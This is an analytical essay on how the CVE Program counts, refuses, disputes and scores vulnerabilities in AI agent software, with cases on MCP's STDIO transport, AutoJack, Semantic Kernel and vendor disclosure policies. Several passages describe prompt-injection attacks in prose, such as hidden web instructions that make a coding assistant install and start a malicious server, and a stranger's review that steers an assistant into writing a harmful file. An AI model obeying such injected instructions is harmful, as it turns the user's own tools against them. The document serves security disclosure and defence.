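The main test is whether the flaws are independently fixable. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, says a flaw meets this test if someone can fix it separately from other bugs. Suppose the photo library lacks a path check and also accepts photos so large that they crash the server. Fixing either problem would leave the other in place, so the library has two vulnerabilities, and a CNA should give them different identifiers (4.2.11). *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft the CVE Program released for comment, proposed this test to replace counting by type of vulnerability.

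Under CVE Program rule 4.1.10, interdependent conditions that cause a vulnerability should count as one vulnerability. The rule's example is an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it, followed by a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its reserved memory. If the buffer overflow happens only when the integer overflow does, the two count as one vulnerability. Rule 4.2.15 requires a single identifier for fully interdependent flaws.

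The hotel assistant's missing path check and its model's openness to injected instructions aren't interdependent in this sense, so a record for the missing check doesn't cover the model's behaviour.

CNAs don't always split flaws as finely as the test allows. Semantic Kernel's download and upload helpers each accepted any path, and Microsoft could have fixed one without the other, but the two flaws appear to share CVE-2026-25592. A CNA that is unsure whether two issues can be fixed independently should assign one identifier (4.2.12).

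### Shared code and shared designs

Rule 4.2.13 covers a single vulnerability that affects several products. If the products are vulnerable because they share code, a CNA must not assign more than one identifier. If they don't share the code, or the CNA isn't sure whether they do, it should assign different identifiers. When an application's developer updates a library to get the fix, the CNA must not treat that update as a new vulnerability (4.1.11). The application's advisory should cite the library's identifier.

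Rule 4.2.14 applies when a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality or specification:

- If there is a secure way to use it, the CNA must assign an identifier to each known vulnerable implementation.
- If there is no secure way to use it, the CNA must assign a single identifier.
- If the CNA is uncertain whether there is a secure way, it should assign different identifiers to the known vulnerable implementations.

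The rule doesn't explain what counts as a secure way to use something. Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules* (2024) criticises this part of the rules, which had the same wording then, and calls the definition of an independently fixable vulnerability too vague to be useful. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, points to two flaws involving HTTP/2, a protocol for web traffic. Neither flaw affected every use of the protocol, and no single fix repaired either. Yet Rapid Reset got one identifier for the protocol (CVE-2023-44487), while CONTINUATION Flood got dozens for individual products and none for the protocol. CNAs could therefore cite a precedent for either approach.

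### Starting a local server in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to external tools and data. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic created it in late 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through MCP, and an MCP client is the part of an application that connects to the server.

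If the client and server run on the same machine, they can use the STDIO transport, which passes messages through the server's standard input and output. The client starts the server itself, so it needs a command made up of a program's name and its arguments. Cantina, a security company, explains that the official SDKs accept these values and start the program on the user's machine.

There is little danger if the application's developer writes the command that starts an MCP server. But some applications have a settings page where users can add servers, and a stranger who can reach that page can enter a command for any program on the machine. As flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* points out, the client checks whether the program is an MCP server only after starting it, so a malicious command will already have run.

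OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, calls this a systemic vulnerability at the core of MCP. OX's researchers report running commands on six live services. They repeatedly asked Anthropic to fix the SDKs, arguing that one change would protect everyone downstream. OX also cites more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, but downloads are a poor measure of exposure because an application can use an SDK without letting strangers choose commands.

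Anthropic didn't dispute how the SDKs behave. It told OX that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default", according to the blog flyingpenguin. The blog's author is a critic who promotes his own security product, but his quotation matches OX's summary, which adds that Anthropic considers developers responsible for cleaning the input. He also reports that Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO adapters.

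The Model Context Protocol project's policy also describes starting the server as intended behaviour and warns that the STDIO transport "is not a sandbox". The reasoning is that a malicious server can already run code because the client has started it. That reasoning answers complaints about a client and server attacking each other, but in most of OX's cases the attacker is a third party who chooses what the client starts.

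### Twelve records for applications

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists twelve CVE identifiers from the company's research, all for individual applications rather than the protocol or its SDKs. OX's main report puts the number at ten, but its table gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same identifier, CVE-2026-33224. The advisory lists CVE-2026-33224 for Bisheng and CVE-2026-30616 for Jaaz.

The applications exposed the command in different ways. In LiteLLM, a logged-in user could add an MCP server with any command (CVE-2026-30623). DocsGPT's settings page offered only network connections, but an attacker could edit the request to specify a STDIO server instead (CVE-2026-26015). Neither attack required prompt injection, so these flaws pass the substitution test.

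The flaw in Windsurf, a coding assistant, did involve a model. Hidden instructions in web content could make Windsurf add a malicious server to its settings and start the server without asking the user (CVE-2026-30615). OX found similar behaviour in other coding assistants, but those asked for at least one click before changing the settings, and their suppliers didn't accept the behaviour as a vulnerability. Whether the user had to approve the action also decided several of the office assistant's cases.

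OX found that different researchers had already reported the pattern in individual products, including LibreChat and Cursor. It also lists Langflow and Letta as vulnerable, with no identifier assigned, so the twelve records undercount even the vulnerable applications OX names.

### How each side would count

The two sides agree on what the SDK does, so the number of records depends on where a CNA thinks the mistake is.

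| Where the mistake is | Rule | Records | Who repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the specification, which nobody can use securely | 4.2.14 | One for MCP | The MCP project, followed by SDKs and applications |
| In the code of each SDK | 4.2.13 | One for each SDK with separate code | SDK maintainers; application developers then update |
| In applications that let strangers choose the command | 4.2.14 | One for each known vulnerable application | Each application's supplier |

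OX claims there is a single root cause, which would fit one record for the specification, but it proposes fixing the SDKs. According to flyingpenguin, official SDKs in ten languages all behave the same way. A Python SDK and a Rust SDK are unlikely to share code, so treating the launching code as defective could produce ten records. Anthropic's position implies that only applications should get records. If an application is meant to let its users run any command too, its supplier may argue that there is no vulnerability.

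OX's own advice makes a single record hard to justify. It tells developers to block user input from reaching the command or to let users run only trusted, pre-configured commands. If that works, developers can use STDIO securely, and rule 4.2.14 requires an identifier for each known vulnerable application. OX also reports that LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT have patched their products, although Anthropic hasn't changed the protocol.

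Flowise, a tool for building agents, is OX's best counterexample. It allowed only certain programs, including `npx`, which runs JavaScript packages. OX got past this by passing a command to `npx` as an argument (CVE-2026-40933). flyingpenguin takes this as proof that developers can't make the design safe. But Flowise restricted only the program, not its arguments, and a fixed list of complete commands would have restricted both. One of OX's own proposals, a list of permitted programs inside the SDK, could fail in the same way.

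Unsafe defaults are another possible argument for an SDK record, and CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) describes the problem that way. The MCP Python SDK already has such a record. According to its description, reproduced in ReleaseAlert's *CVE History*, versions before 1.23.0 left a protection off by default for servers using HTTP. Without it, a malicious website could get around the browser's restrictions and send requests to a server on the user's machine. Developers could have configured the protection themselves, but the record still named the SDK.

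That case differs from STDIO because the SDK itself supplied the unsafe setting. With STDIO, the SDK has no default command, and the danger comes when an application takes one from someone it shouldn't trust. The project also gave some warning. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) describes local servers as attractive targets because they may have direct access to the user's system. According to Cantina, the project's guidance also calls for explicit consent, transparency and sandboxing.

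The current rules are therefore better read as supporting separate records for applications. The SDK's design may still be flawed. OX also proposed requiring developers to turn on a "dangerous mode" before using commands with changing arguments, which might have prevented some of these mistakes. Rule 4.2.14 determines how many identifiers to assign, but a supplier can improve its product without a CVE record.

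If a CNA decided that the SDKs were at fault, the supplier would now be the MCP project, not Anthropic alone. The project's maintainers check whether a flaw reported in one SDK affects the others and get identifiers through GitHub's CNA. If an application supplier and the supplier of an upstream library are both CNAs, the application supplier must notify the library's supplier of a flaw in the library and let it decide first whether to assign an identifier (4.2.16.6). Disagreements about that decision go through the CVE Program's dispute process.

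### AutoJack and code that never reached a release

Microsoft's AutoJack research, published on 18 June 2026, describes an attack on AutoGen Studio, a visual interface for trying out agents built with AutoGen, Microsoft Research's multi-agent framework. The attack begins when an agent on the developer's machine opens a malicious web page. Code in the page connects to AutoGen Studio on the same machine and sends it a command, which AutoGen Studio runs as if it were starting an MCP server.

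Microsoft identifies three weaknesses:

- AutoGen Studio accepted connections that appeared to come from the same machine. Microsoft says that the agent's browser passed this check because it ran there, although browsers normally report the site a page came from, not the machine displaying it.
- The login check skipped the addresses used for MCP, and the code behind them didn't make a check of its own.
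- AutoGen Studio took the command from the web address of the connection and ran it without restricting which program it could start.

Microsoft calls these weaknesses independent. The maintainers fixed the last two with separate changes, so a CNA could assign an identifier to each. It could instead assign only one, reasoning that running any command was dangerous mainly because strangers could reach the connection without logging in. A CNA that is still unsure should assign only one under rule 4.2.12.

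AutoGen Studio's repair supports counting STDIO flaws by application, because it didn't depend on a change to MCP. AutoGen Studio now stores the command on the server beforehand, and the connection can refer to it only by a session number. It also requires MCP connections to pass the normal login check.

Before counting flaws, a CNA would have to decide whether AutoJack qualifies for a record. Microsoft gives no CVE identifier in its account and says the vulnerable MCP connection never appeared in a release on the Python Package Index (PyPI), where most Python users get packages. It found no trace of the connection in the 55 Python files of the current release, 0.4.2.2. Confusingly, Microsoft also describes the faulty login exception as part of "the version on PyPI", but the attack wouldn't work there without the connection.

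The code was still in a public GitHub repository, which exposed developers who built AutoGen Studio from the main branch after the MCP feature was added and before the flaw was fixed. Rule 4.2.10 recommends against assigning CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities in products that "are not and were never publicly available", but it doesn't mention releases or repositories.

A supplier could argue that a product becomes available only when its maintainers release it, and that development code always contains unfinished work. Excluding unreleased code would keep the CVE list free of mistakes that programmers correct before most users see them. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's criteria, which require the issue to exist in a released product, would also exclude AutoJack.

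The wording of the CVE rule favours the other reading. AutoGen Studio and the vulnerable code were both publicly available, even though Microsoft hadn't packaged that code. People who had built it themselves also had to take action, which rule 4.2.2.2 lists as one reason for a CNA to publish a vulnerability. Rule 4.2.10 therefore doesn't clearly prevent a record, although a CNA could reasonably decide that a short-lived flaw in development code doesn't need one.

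A record would have to describe the affected versions unusually carefully. When Microsoft wrote its account, the main branch was at version 0.7.2, while the safe PyPI release was 0.4.2.2. If the record listed every version before 0.7.2 as affected, scanners would alert everyone using the safe release. The record would have to identify the vulnerable range by dates or code changes instead, and a scanner that reads only version numbers couldn't use that range.

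### Three libraries and forty applications

In this invented example, a framework's supplier publishes a file-saving helper but doesn't include it in the framework. Three libraries copy the helper's code, and forty applications each use one of those libraries. Ten of the applications set every file name themselves, while in the other thirty a stranger's text can influence the name. Of those thirty, eighteen are public products and twelve are tools that companies built only for their own staff.

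| Reading | Records | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| The helper should have checked the path, and the libraries share its code (4.2.13) | 1, covering three libraries | Three library suppliers repair their copies; forty application developers update |
| The helper should have checked the path, but each library rewrote it, or the CNA can't tell (4.2.13) | 3 | Three library suppliers make repairs; forty application developers update |
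| The helper is documented as writing anywhere, and applications can restrict the path (4.2.14) | 18 | Thirty application developers add a check |
| The helper's specification requires it to accept any path a stranger sends (4.2.14) | 1, for the specification | The framework's supplier changes it; three libraries and forty applications follow |

The last row assumes different facts from the original example, in which ten of the forty applications already use the helper safely. If the helper's specification left no safe option, all forty would be vulnerable.

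A flaw in code copied into three libraries gets one CVE record, even though each library needs its own fix. The rule against assigning several identifiers to shared code (4.2.13) is binding. A library supplier could argue for a separate identifier because its copy can be fixed independently, but separating such flaws is only a recommendation (4.2.11). It is less clear whether code still counts as shared after each library has edited its copy. The rules don't specify how similar the copies must be, so the CNA has to judge.

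Eighteen records is also the maximum, because Rule 4.2.14 covers only known vulnerable implementations. If a researcher tests six of the public applications and finds all six vulnerable, there will be six records, and the other twelve suppliers may never learn of the problem. The twelve in-house tools would normally get no records, even though their developers need to add the same check. A record for the libraries could alert all of these suppliers and developers through an ordinary scanner, but under this reading the libraries have no flaw to record.

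## Reporting, refusing and disputing an agent flaw

Before a CNA can count flaws or name a product, someone has to convince it that a flaw exists. That is harder for an agent than for the photo library, whose maintainers can try a bad file name and get the same result every time. An agent's behaviour also depends on the model, its instructions, the connected tools and chance.

### What a report has to show

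The CVE rules require only "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability. Speakers at the CVE Program's forum in July 2026 wanted more from researchers. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation asked for a proof of concept, tests and, where possible, a proposed patch. Stig Palmquist, who spoke about the burden on open-source maintainers, wanted only as much detail as they need to understand and reproduce the problem.

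For an agent flaw, reproducing the problem takes some extra information. This is what a report on the hotel assistant's harmful file might include:

| Detail | In the hotel assistant | Why the supplier needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact model and the date of the test | A model update can stop the attack without anyone repairing the flaw |
| System prompt | The developer's full instructions to the model | Different instructions may change how readily the model obeys a review |
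| Enabled tools and settings | `read_page` and `save_itinerary`, with automatic invocation | The researcher may have turned off a protection |
| Where the hostile text entered | A stranger's review, returned by `read_page` | The attacker may have needed other access |
| Attempts and successes | 3 successes in 20 runs | The supplier needs to know how many times to try |
| Test without the model | A direct call to `save_itinerary` with the same file name | The code may be unsafe whatever the model does |

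The number of attempts matters because a supplier that tries an attack too few times may close the report as impossible to reproduce. If the attack works in 3 runs out of 20 and each run is independent, a supplier that tries it five times has about a 44% chance of seeing no success (0.85^5).

The test without the model applies the substitution test, and it is often the most persuasive part of a report. A maintainer can call `save_itinerary` from a short script, without paying for a model or waiting for it to produce the bad call, and reuse the script to check the repair. If the file appears in the login folder, the supplier can't blame the whole problem on the model. If the function rejects the path, the researcher has probably found a weakness in the model or in how the application uses it, and many suppliers handle those reports differently.

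Some reports need more evidence than a direct call to the tool. For a general-purpose `write_file` tool, the reporter also has to identify a limit that the tool should have enforced. For Semantic Kernel's download helper, the reporter has to show that the framework offered the function to the model. A report on the leaked salary spreadsheet would need a promise from the supplier, or a good argument that the supplier made one implicitly, and a careful record of the runs.

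### Microsoft's refusal over Semantic Kernel

In *The Orchestration Trust Gap*, Ponte (2026) claims to have found six ways around the fix for CVE-2026-25592, the flaw in the download helper. By his account, he sent Microsoft the report on 24 March 2026 with recordings of the attack, and Microsoft closed the case on 8 April as "Developer Error", on the grounds that the framework's orchestration layer isn't responsible for cleaning input. Microsoft assigned no new identifier, and Ponte published his findings on 25 April. This is only his side of the exchange.

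In two of Ponte's five recordings, a model makes the tool call, and in the other three he invokes the framework by hand. Using both methods is sensible, but the version numbers undermine the evidence. According to MITRE's record, the flaw affects .NET versions before 1.71.0. Ponte ran all three manual tests on versions 1.47.0 and 1.48.0, which by that numbering came before the fix. He dates the release of 1.48.0 to 21 April 2026, which doesn't fit the record either. Only one recording, in which a model made the call, used a version later than 1.71.0.

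If that recording is accurate, a model could still overwrite an application's source code in version 1.74.0. Responsibility depends on who wrote the function that saved the file. If the function came with Semantic Kernel and was supposed to write only inside one folder, Microsoft had a defect to fix. If the application's developer wrote it, "Developer Error" is a fair description, since Microsoft tells developers to treat any argument a model can influence as hostile. A direct call to a named Semantic Kernel function in version 1.74.0 would have been much better evidence than the recording.

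Ponte also argues that Microsoft quietly fixed some of what he reported. One change made a document plugin refuse any folder that the developer hasn't permitted. He gives conflicting dates for this change. In one place he says Microsoft merged it on 11 April. In another he says 7 April, and also dates the change to 18 March, six days before his report. If Microsoft proposed it on 18 March, his report can't have prompted it. The change could still support a CVE record under rule 4.1.3.6 if Microsoft made it to address a vulnerability, but in its title Microsoft described the change only as hardening the defaults.

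A month after this refusal, Microsoft's own researchers blamed Semantic Kernel for trusting model output. The two positions are compatible if Microsoft accepts responsibility for the tools it ships and leaves developers responsible for the ones they write.

### Who decides after a refusal

Microsoft is a CNA, so it gets the first chance to assign an identifier for a flaw in its own products. If it refuses, the next step depends on whether the flaw is public.

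Under rule 4.2.1.2 of the CVE Program's current rules, a public flaw goes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs, if within 72 hours the supplier's CNA refuses to assign an identifier or doesn't answer. It also goes to the Root if the CNA has announced in advance that it won't assign one. The Root must decide for itself whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must direct a CNA of last resort or another suitable CNA to assign an identifier, no later than 72 hours after learning of the refusal.

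Rule 4.2.1.3, on unpublished flaws, sets no such deadline. If the supplier's CNA decides there is no vulnerability, the researcher has to start a formal dispute. If the CNA accepts there is a vulnerability but declines to assign an identifier, the researcher can ask a CNA of last resort to assign one and publish the record. A researcher who is also a CNA with suitable scope can assign the identifier directly.

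A researcher who hasn't published therefore has fewer ways to force a decision than one who has. This gives researchers an incentive to publish, which is awkward in a system that relies on coordinated disclosure. Under the current rules, Ponte would have needed to start a dispute before 25 April, but once he had published, Microsoft's refusal could have sent the question to a Root. His timeline doesn't mention a dispute.

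Suppliers can also lose their right to decide first. A CNA must let people request an identifier without accepting terms that restrict assigning it or publishing the record (3.2.4.2). A supplier that accepts requests only through a bug bounty with a strict secrecy clause might fail this requirement, and the researcher could then go to another CNA.

It is unclear when the 72 hours begin. According to the CVE Program's Board minutes for 7 January 2026, the limit on assignment starts only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists. That is hard to reconcile with the current rule for public flaws, which sends a case to a Root if the supplier is silent for 72 hours, even though the Root hasn't yet determined anything. Board members acknowledged in January that ambiguous wording could cause misunderstandings, and this ambiguity remains in version 4.2.0.

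The Board was discussing a refusal that had been reversed. A supplier's CNA did not consider a reported issue a vulnerability, and a second CNA raised a dispute with MITRE on the researcher's behalf. MITRE put the two CNAs in contact, and the second eventually published a record. The minutes don't name either CNA or describe the flaw.

When a researcher wins a dispute, MITRE, as a CNA of last resort, handles the case as an ordinary request alongside its other pending submissions. It checks for reasonable evidence as far as is practical, but it doesn't coordinate between researcher and supplier, and it won't publish a record for a flaw that isn't public. MITRE says these cases are common when a supplier uses a "bug bar", assigning identifiers only to flaws above a certain level of risk. An agent flaw that works in only a few runs out of twenty could easily fall below that level.

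### Disputed and rejected records

Suppliers and third parties can also object to a record after publication. Under the CVE Program's (2022) dispute policy, they must send written reasons to the responsible CNA, which has three business days to acknowledge them and normally five more to decide. Either side can then appeal to the Root, to the top-level Root above it and finally to the Council of Roots, which may decline to hear the case.

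One of the policy's examples closely resembles the Agno record. In the example, a CNA of last resort publishes a record based on a researcher's claim, the developer replies that the product is behaving as intended, and neither can prove the other wrong. Agno could dispute CVE-2026-37003 in the same way by citing its documented warnings. Under the policy, a patch for a bug also doesn't prove there was a vulnerability, which weakens arguments like Ponte's that rely on later code changes.

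A "disputed" tag leaves the record published but adds an explanation of the disagreement. The tag can be temporary or indefinite, as Board members discuss in *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the CVE programme's podcast, We Speak CVE. Rejection withdraws the record. A CNA may reject a record because no vulnerability exists, the record duplicates another or the CNA has merged several identifiers, and the CNA must explain why (4.5.3).

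The tag suits agent flaws because the two sides often agree about what happened but disagree about whether it was supposed to happen. An earlier guide, the CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, already noted that one person's vulnerability is "another person's intended functionality".

Formal disputes are rare. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, counted about 40,000 records with 2025 identifiers. In early January 2026, 120 of them were tagged as disputed. CNAs had rejected 18 records that had been disputed and 85 published records that had not. Disputed records from 2024 were rejected more often, with 82 rejected and 105 still in dispute. Beardsley suggests that disputes may be rare because most records are sound, or because the process is so much trouble that few people bother.

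NVD's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail*, a disputed record, describes a command injection flaw in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and in the Claude Agent SDK. When the software opens an editor for writing a prompt, it can put a crafted file path into a shell command. The flaw as described doesn't depend on a model's decisions, so a researcher could test it without a model. But the test wouldn't show whether an attacker could realistically choose the path, and people could still disagree about that.

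### What suppliers exclude in advance

Some refusals are predictable because the supplier has published its exclusions. OpenAI (2025) published a CVE policy on 20 November 2025 that excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour or content, and directs researchers to separate channels for them. OpenAI generally assigns identifiers for flaws in software it distributes, but generally not for flaws on its own servers. A flaw must also be exploitable and important, and OpenAI won't assign identifiers for misconfigurations or for fixes that only add another layer of defence.

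The policy doesn't mention prompt injection. If an injected instruction made an OpenAI product leak a user's files, the flaw would fall within the policy's general scope because it harmed confidentiality, even though the leak began with the model's behaviour. But OpenAI would probably not assign an identifier if it could fix the flaw on its servers. Microsoft did publish a record for EchoLeak, a prompt-injection leak that it could also fix on its own servers.

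OpenAI's approach to server-side flaws is also hard to reconcile with rule 4.2.3, which includes cloud services and artificial intelligence among the types of technology that can't be the sole basis for a decision. OpenAI could reply that its policy is qualified by the word "generally" and that customers have nothing to install. Even so, the policy may count as advance notice that OpenAI won't assign CVE IDs. If a researcher published a server-side flaw, a Root might then have to decide whether it was a vulnerability.

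Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from its bug bounty for infrastructure and code, and gives a separate email address for reporting them. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers technical flaws in its own systems and, unlike OpenAI's CVE policy, includes misconfigurations. The two policies aren't directly comparable, because a company can accept a report, fix the problem and pay the researcher without assigning a CVE ID. Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). If its CNA scope includes its own products, Anthropic now decides first whether a newly reported flaw in Claude Code gets a CVE ID.

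*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes Google's and Microsoft's positions up to August 2025. Google rejected jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and partly because preventing them completely might be impossible. It had a separate programme for reports of abuse. Microsoft changed its AI policies more often than any other vendor in the study, mostly to adjust rewards, and published a separate table for rating AI flaws.

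Google's first reason helps distinguish jailbreaks from most agent flaws. A user who talks a chatbot into writing something offensive affects only their own conversation, but someone who writes a malicious hotel review attacks another user's conversation. Google's second reason applies to both jailbreaks and agent flaws.

### What 264 AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues started from product lists in nine AI categories compiled by Gartner, a market research firm, which gave them 264 companies. They found that 96 (36%) had no public way to report a vulnerability. Among data science and machine learning platforms, the figure was 68%. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The study counted how often those policies placed each kind of flaw in or out of scope:

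| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection comes from only 14 mentions, and the figures describe written policies, not decisions on actual reports. Still, companies appear to be much more willing to accept a report that identifies a harm than one that identifies only an attack technique. The leaked salary spreadsheet could be described as prompt injection or as unauthorised access to data, and every policy that mentioned data access accepted it. A researcher should describe both, preferably starting with the unauthorised access.

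The companies' most common reason for exclusion was a lack of demonstrable impact (8 mentions), followed by expected model behaviour (7), results that nobody could reproduce (5), low risk (4) and flaws that the company couldn't patch (2). NVIDIA's argument that CVE identifiers are for fixable flaws therefore seems to play a fairly small part in these policies. A reporter can answer the objection about reproduction with a record of the attempts, and may be able to answer the one about expected behaviour with a test that doesn't involve the model.

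The study groups 103 companies as "restrictive", but this label can mislead. The group includes companies with no reporting channel at all, which probably make up most of it. These companies may not have thought about AI flaws, or about vulnerability reports of any kind. Of the companies that published separate rewards for AI flaws, nine offered more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four offered less.

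### Thousands of reports from AI tools

Reports on agent flaws now compete for attention with a growing number of bugs that AI tools find in ordinary software. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026), GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE identifiers in 2026 by early August. GitHub's Madison Ficorilli believed this was already an annual record for any CNA. The US agency CISA was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time. In a survey that the organisers of the July forum treated as a trial, some participants said the number of reports had risen at least tenfold.

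The quality of the reports has changed too. Ficorilli said that inaccurate AI-generated reports were widespread in the first four months of 2026. Most reports since then have been valid, but the false ones have become harder to recognise, and a maintainer may find it easier to change the code than to work out whether a report is right. At the forum, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA described submissions with fabricated evidence. Jessy Ayala's team is developing MINT, a tool that checks, among other things, whether the files and functions named in a report exist. Reports on agent flaws are especially easy to fake convincingly, because a transcript of a model misbehaving is just text. A short script that calls the faulty function is much easier to check.

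Anthropic's own search for bugs gives some idea of the scale. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes a total of 1,596 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had disclosed to 281 open-source projects by 22 May. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 findings. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of these and patched 629, about 12% of those reported. The low figure doesn't mean the other reports were wrong, since some will be too recent for maintainers to have had time to fix.

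Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that this figure includes duplicates and findings marked "won't fix", so a maintainer wouldn't necessarily accept a confirmed finding as a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says the company aims to send human-reviewed reports and to pace them to suit maintainers. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the findings directly to maintainers, with a warning on the dashboard that these may include false positives.

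As part of its response, the CVE Program recently granted OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status under a six-month pilot, so that they can assign identifiers to flaws their models find in other people's software. Participants must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding and suggest a fix where feasible. They can't assign an identifier if the supplier is a CNA, so an AI company that found a flaw in Semantic Kernel would have to report it to Microsoft.

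If the supplier isn't a CNA, the AI company must tell the supplier that it can choose one. After 72 hours, the AI company may assign an identifier and publish a record itself if nobody else has done so. Three days is very little time for a volunteer who maintains a small agent framework. The pilot offers some protection by also requiring participants to notify maintainers before disclosure and avoid needlessly exposing flaws that have no fix.

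The pilot bars assigning identifiers where the exposure is unsupported or has no real-world relevance. This is stricter than the general advice to assign when in doubt (4.4.3). The stricter rule seems sensible for companies that can produce thousands of findings, but it is risky for agents because deployers often connect tools in combinations that the supplier never planned for. The company testing an agent may therefore dismiss a setup as unrealistic when someone is using it for ordinary office work.

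### A separate process for model flaws

In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell and Ghosh (2024) proposed a separate process for handling flaws in machine-learning models, called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. It would also cover bias and other harms that aren't security vulnerabilities.

One of their reasons is that everyone expects models to make some mistakes. The developer of a spam filter learns very little from a single unwanted message in an inbox, and even thousands might only mean that the filter needs more training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter. Somebody therefore has to decide whether a set of failures exceeds the normal error rate, which a CNA doesn't usually have to do for a missing path check.

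Judging a flaw report also requires knowing what the model is supposed to do. Cattell and Ghosh suggest defining this with model cards, documents in which developers describe a model's purpose and performance. An adjudication process would then decide which reports are valid, balancing the interests of suppliers and the wider community.

Flaws in the software around a model would still go to the responsible CNA. The hotel assistant's missing path check would get a CVE record, while evidence that its model follows instructions in strangers' reviews unusually often could go through the new process. The proposal would be particularly useful for the accidental fault discussed earlier, in which an update makes a model follow injected instructions far more often. It would help less with prompt injection in general. Cattell and Ghosh acknowledge that flaws common to all models of a type may not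 be fixable with current technology, and that suppliers often give reports of them low priority.

Since 2024, AI companies have set up parts of this separately. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have their own channels for reports about model behaviour and decide for themselves which reports are valid. Other work, including the AI Working Group's playbook and the researcher pilot, has stayed within the CVE system. On 29 April 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit security organisation, announced that its AI foundation had become a CNA.

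There is a good case for keeping one system for agent flaws. A researcher often can't tell at first whether the fault lies in the model, the framework or a tool, and with a second process they would have to choose where to report it before anyone had investigated. The harmful itinerary could be split between two reports, and neither reader would see the whole attack. Scanners and other databases also depend on CVE identifiers. The European Union's vulnerability database is built around them, and Elizabeth Eigner of Microsoft said in August that nobody wants several platforms that are out of sync.

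The main objection is that the CVE programme may lack the capacity. Katie Noble, a CVE Board member who works at Intel, said at the same conference that she didn't think the programme could keep up with the current number of vulnerabilities. Judging models' error rates would add a slow and unfamiliar task. Participants in the July forum supported further work on data standards and CVE processes but reached no clear consensus on how far to change the programme.

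Cattell and Ghosh's division of work is still reasonable if one report can go to both processes. A CNA could handle what a supplier can fix in code, and an independent adjudicator could use the same evidence to judge the model's error rate. Without such an adjudicator, a researcher who can show only that a model obeyed a hostile review in 3 of 20 runs has to report it to the model's developer and accept the developer's judgment of whether that is too many.

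## Scoring severity when the attack runs through a model

An attack that works in 3 runs out of 20 is hard to score because CVSS has no field for a success rate. Several CVSS metrics also become ambiguous when there is a model between the attacker and the faulty code.

FIRST, a non-profit that helps incident response teams, owns and manages CVSS. The Semantic Kernel and Copilot records use version 3.1. Its base score covers properties of a flaw that stay the same over time and across users, and it assumes a reasonable worst case. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* stresses that the score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. Some rules still depend on the score; the guide notes that merchants who follow the payment card industry's security standard must show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. If the travel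 company takes card payments, a flaw scoring either 7.5 or 9.8 would break that rule, but the difference could determine which flaw its engineers fix first.

### The formula, with one worked example

An analyst answers eight questions. FIRST assigns a constant to most of the answers.

| Metric | Question | Answers and constants |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close must the attacker be? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
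| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (low 0.68 and high 0.5 if scope changes) |
| User interaction | Must someone other than the attacker take part? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Does the harm reach resources under a different security authority? | Unchanged or changed; this selects the formula |
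| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | How much of each does the victim lose? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The formula has two parts, exploitability and impact:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- Impact sub-score (ISS) = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A), where C, I and A are the constants for confidentiality, integrity and availability
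- Impact = 6.42 × ISS when scope stays the same
- Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15 when scope changes

A flaw with no impact scores 0. Otherwise, the base score is the sum of exploitability and impact, multiplied by 1.08 if scope is changed. The analyst caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place.

CVE-2026-26030, the flaw in Semantic Kernel's search filter, lets an attacker run a program on the agent's machine, so all three impacts are high. This gives an ISS of 1 − 0.44³ = 0.9148 and, with unchanged scope, an impact of 5.873. If the attacker works over the network, needs no privileges and depends on no one else, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. The sum is 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8. The model raises doubts about two of these answers, and changing them produces quite different scores:

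| Change | Exploitability | Impact | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.887 | 5.873 | 9.760 | 9.8 |
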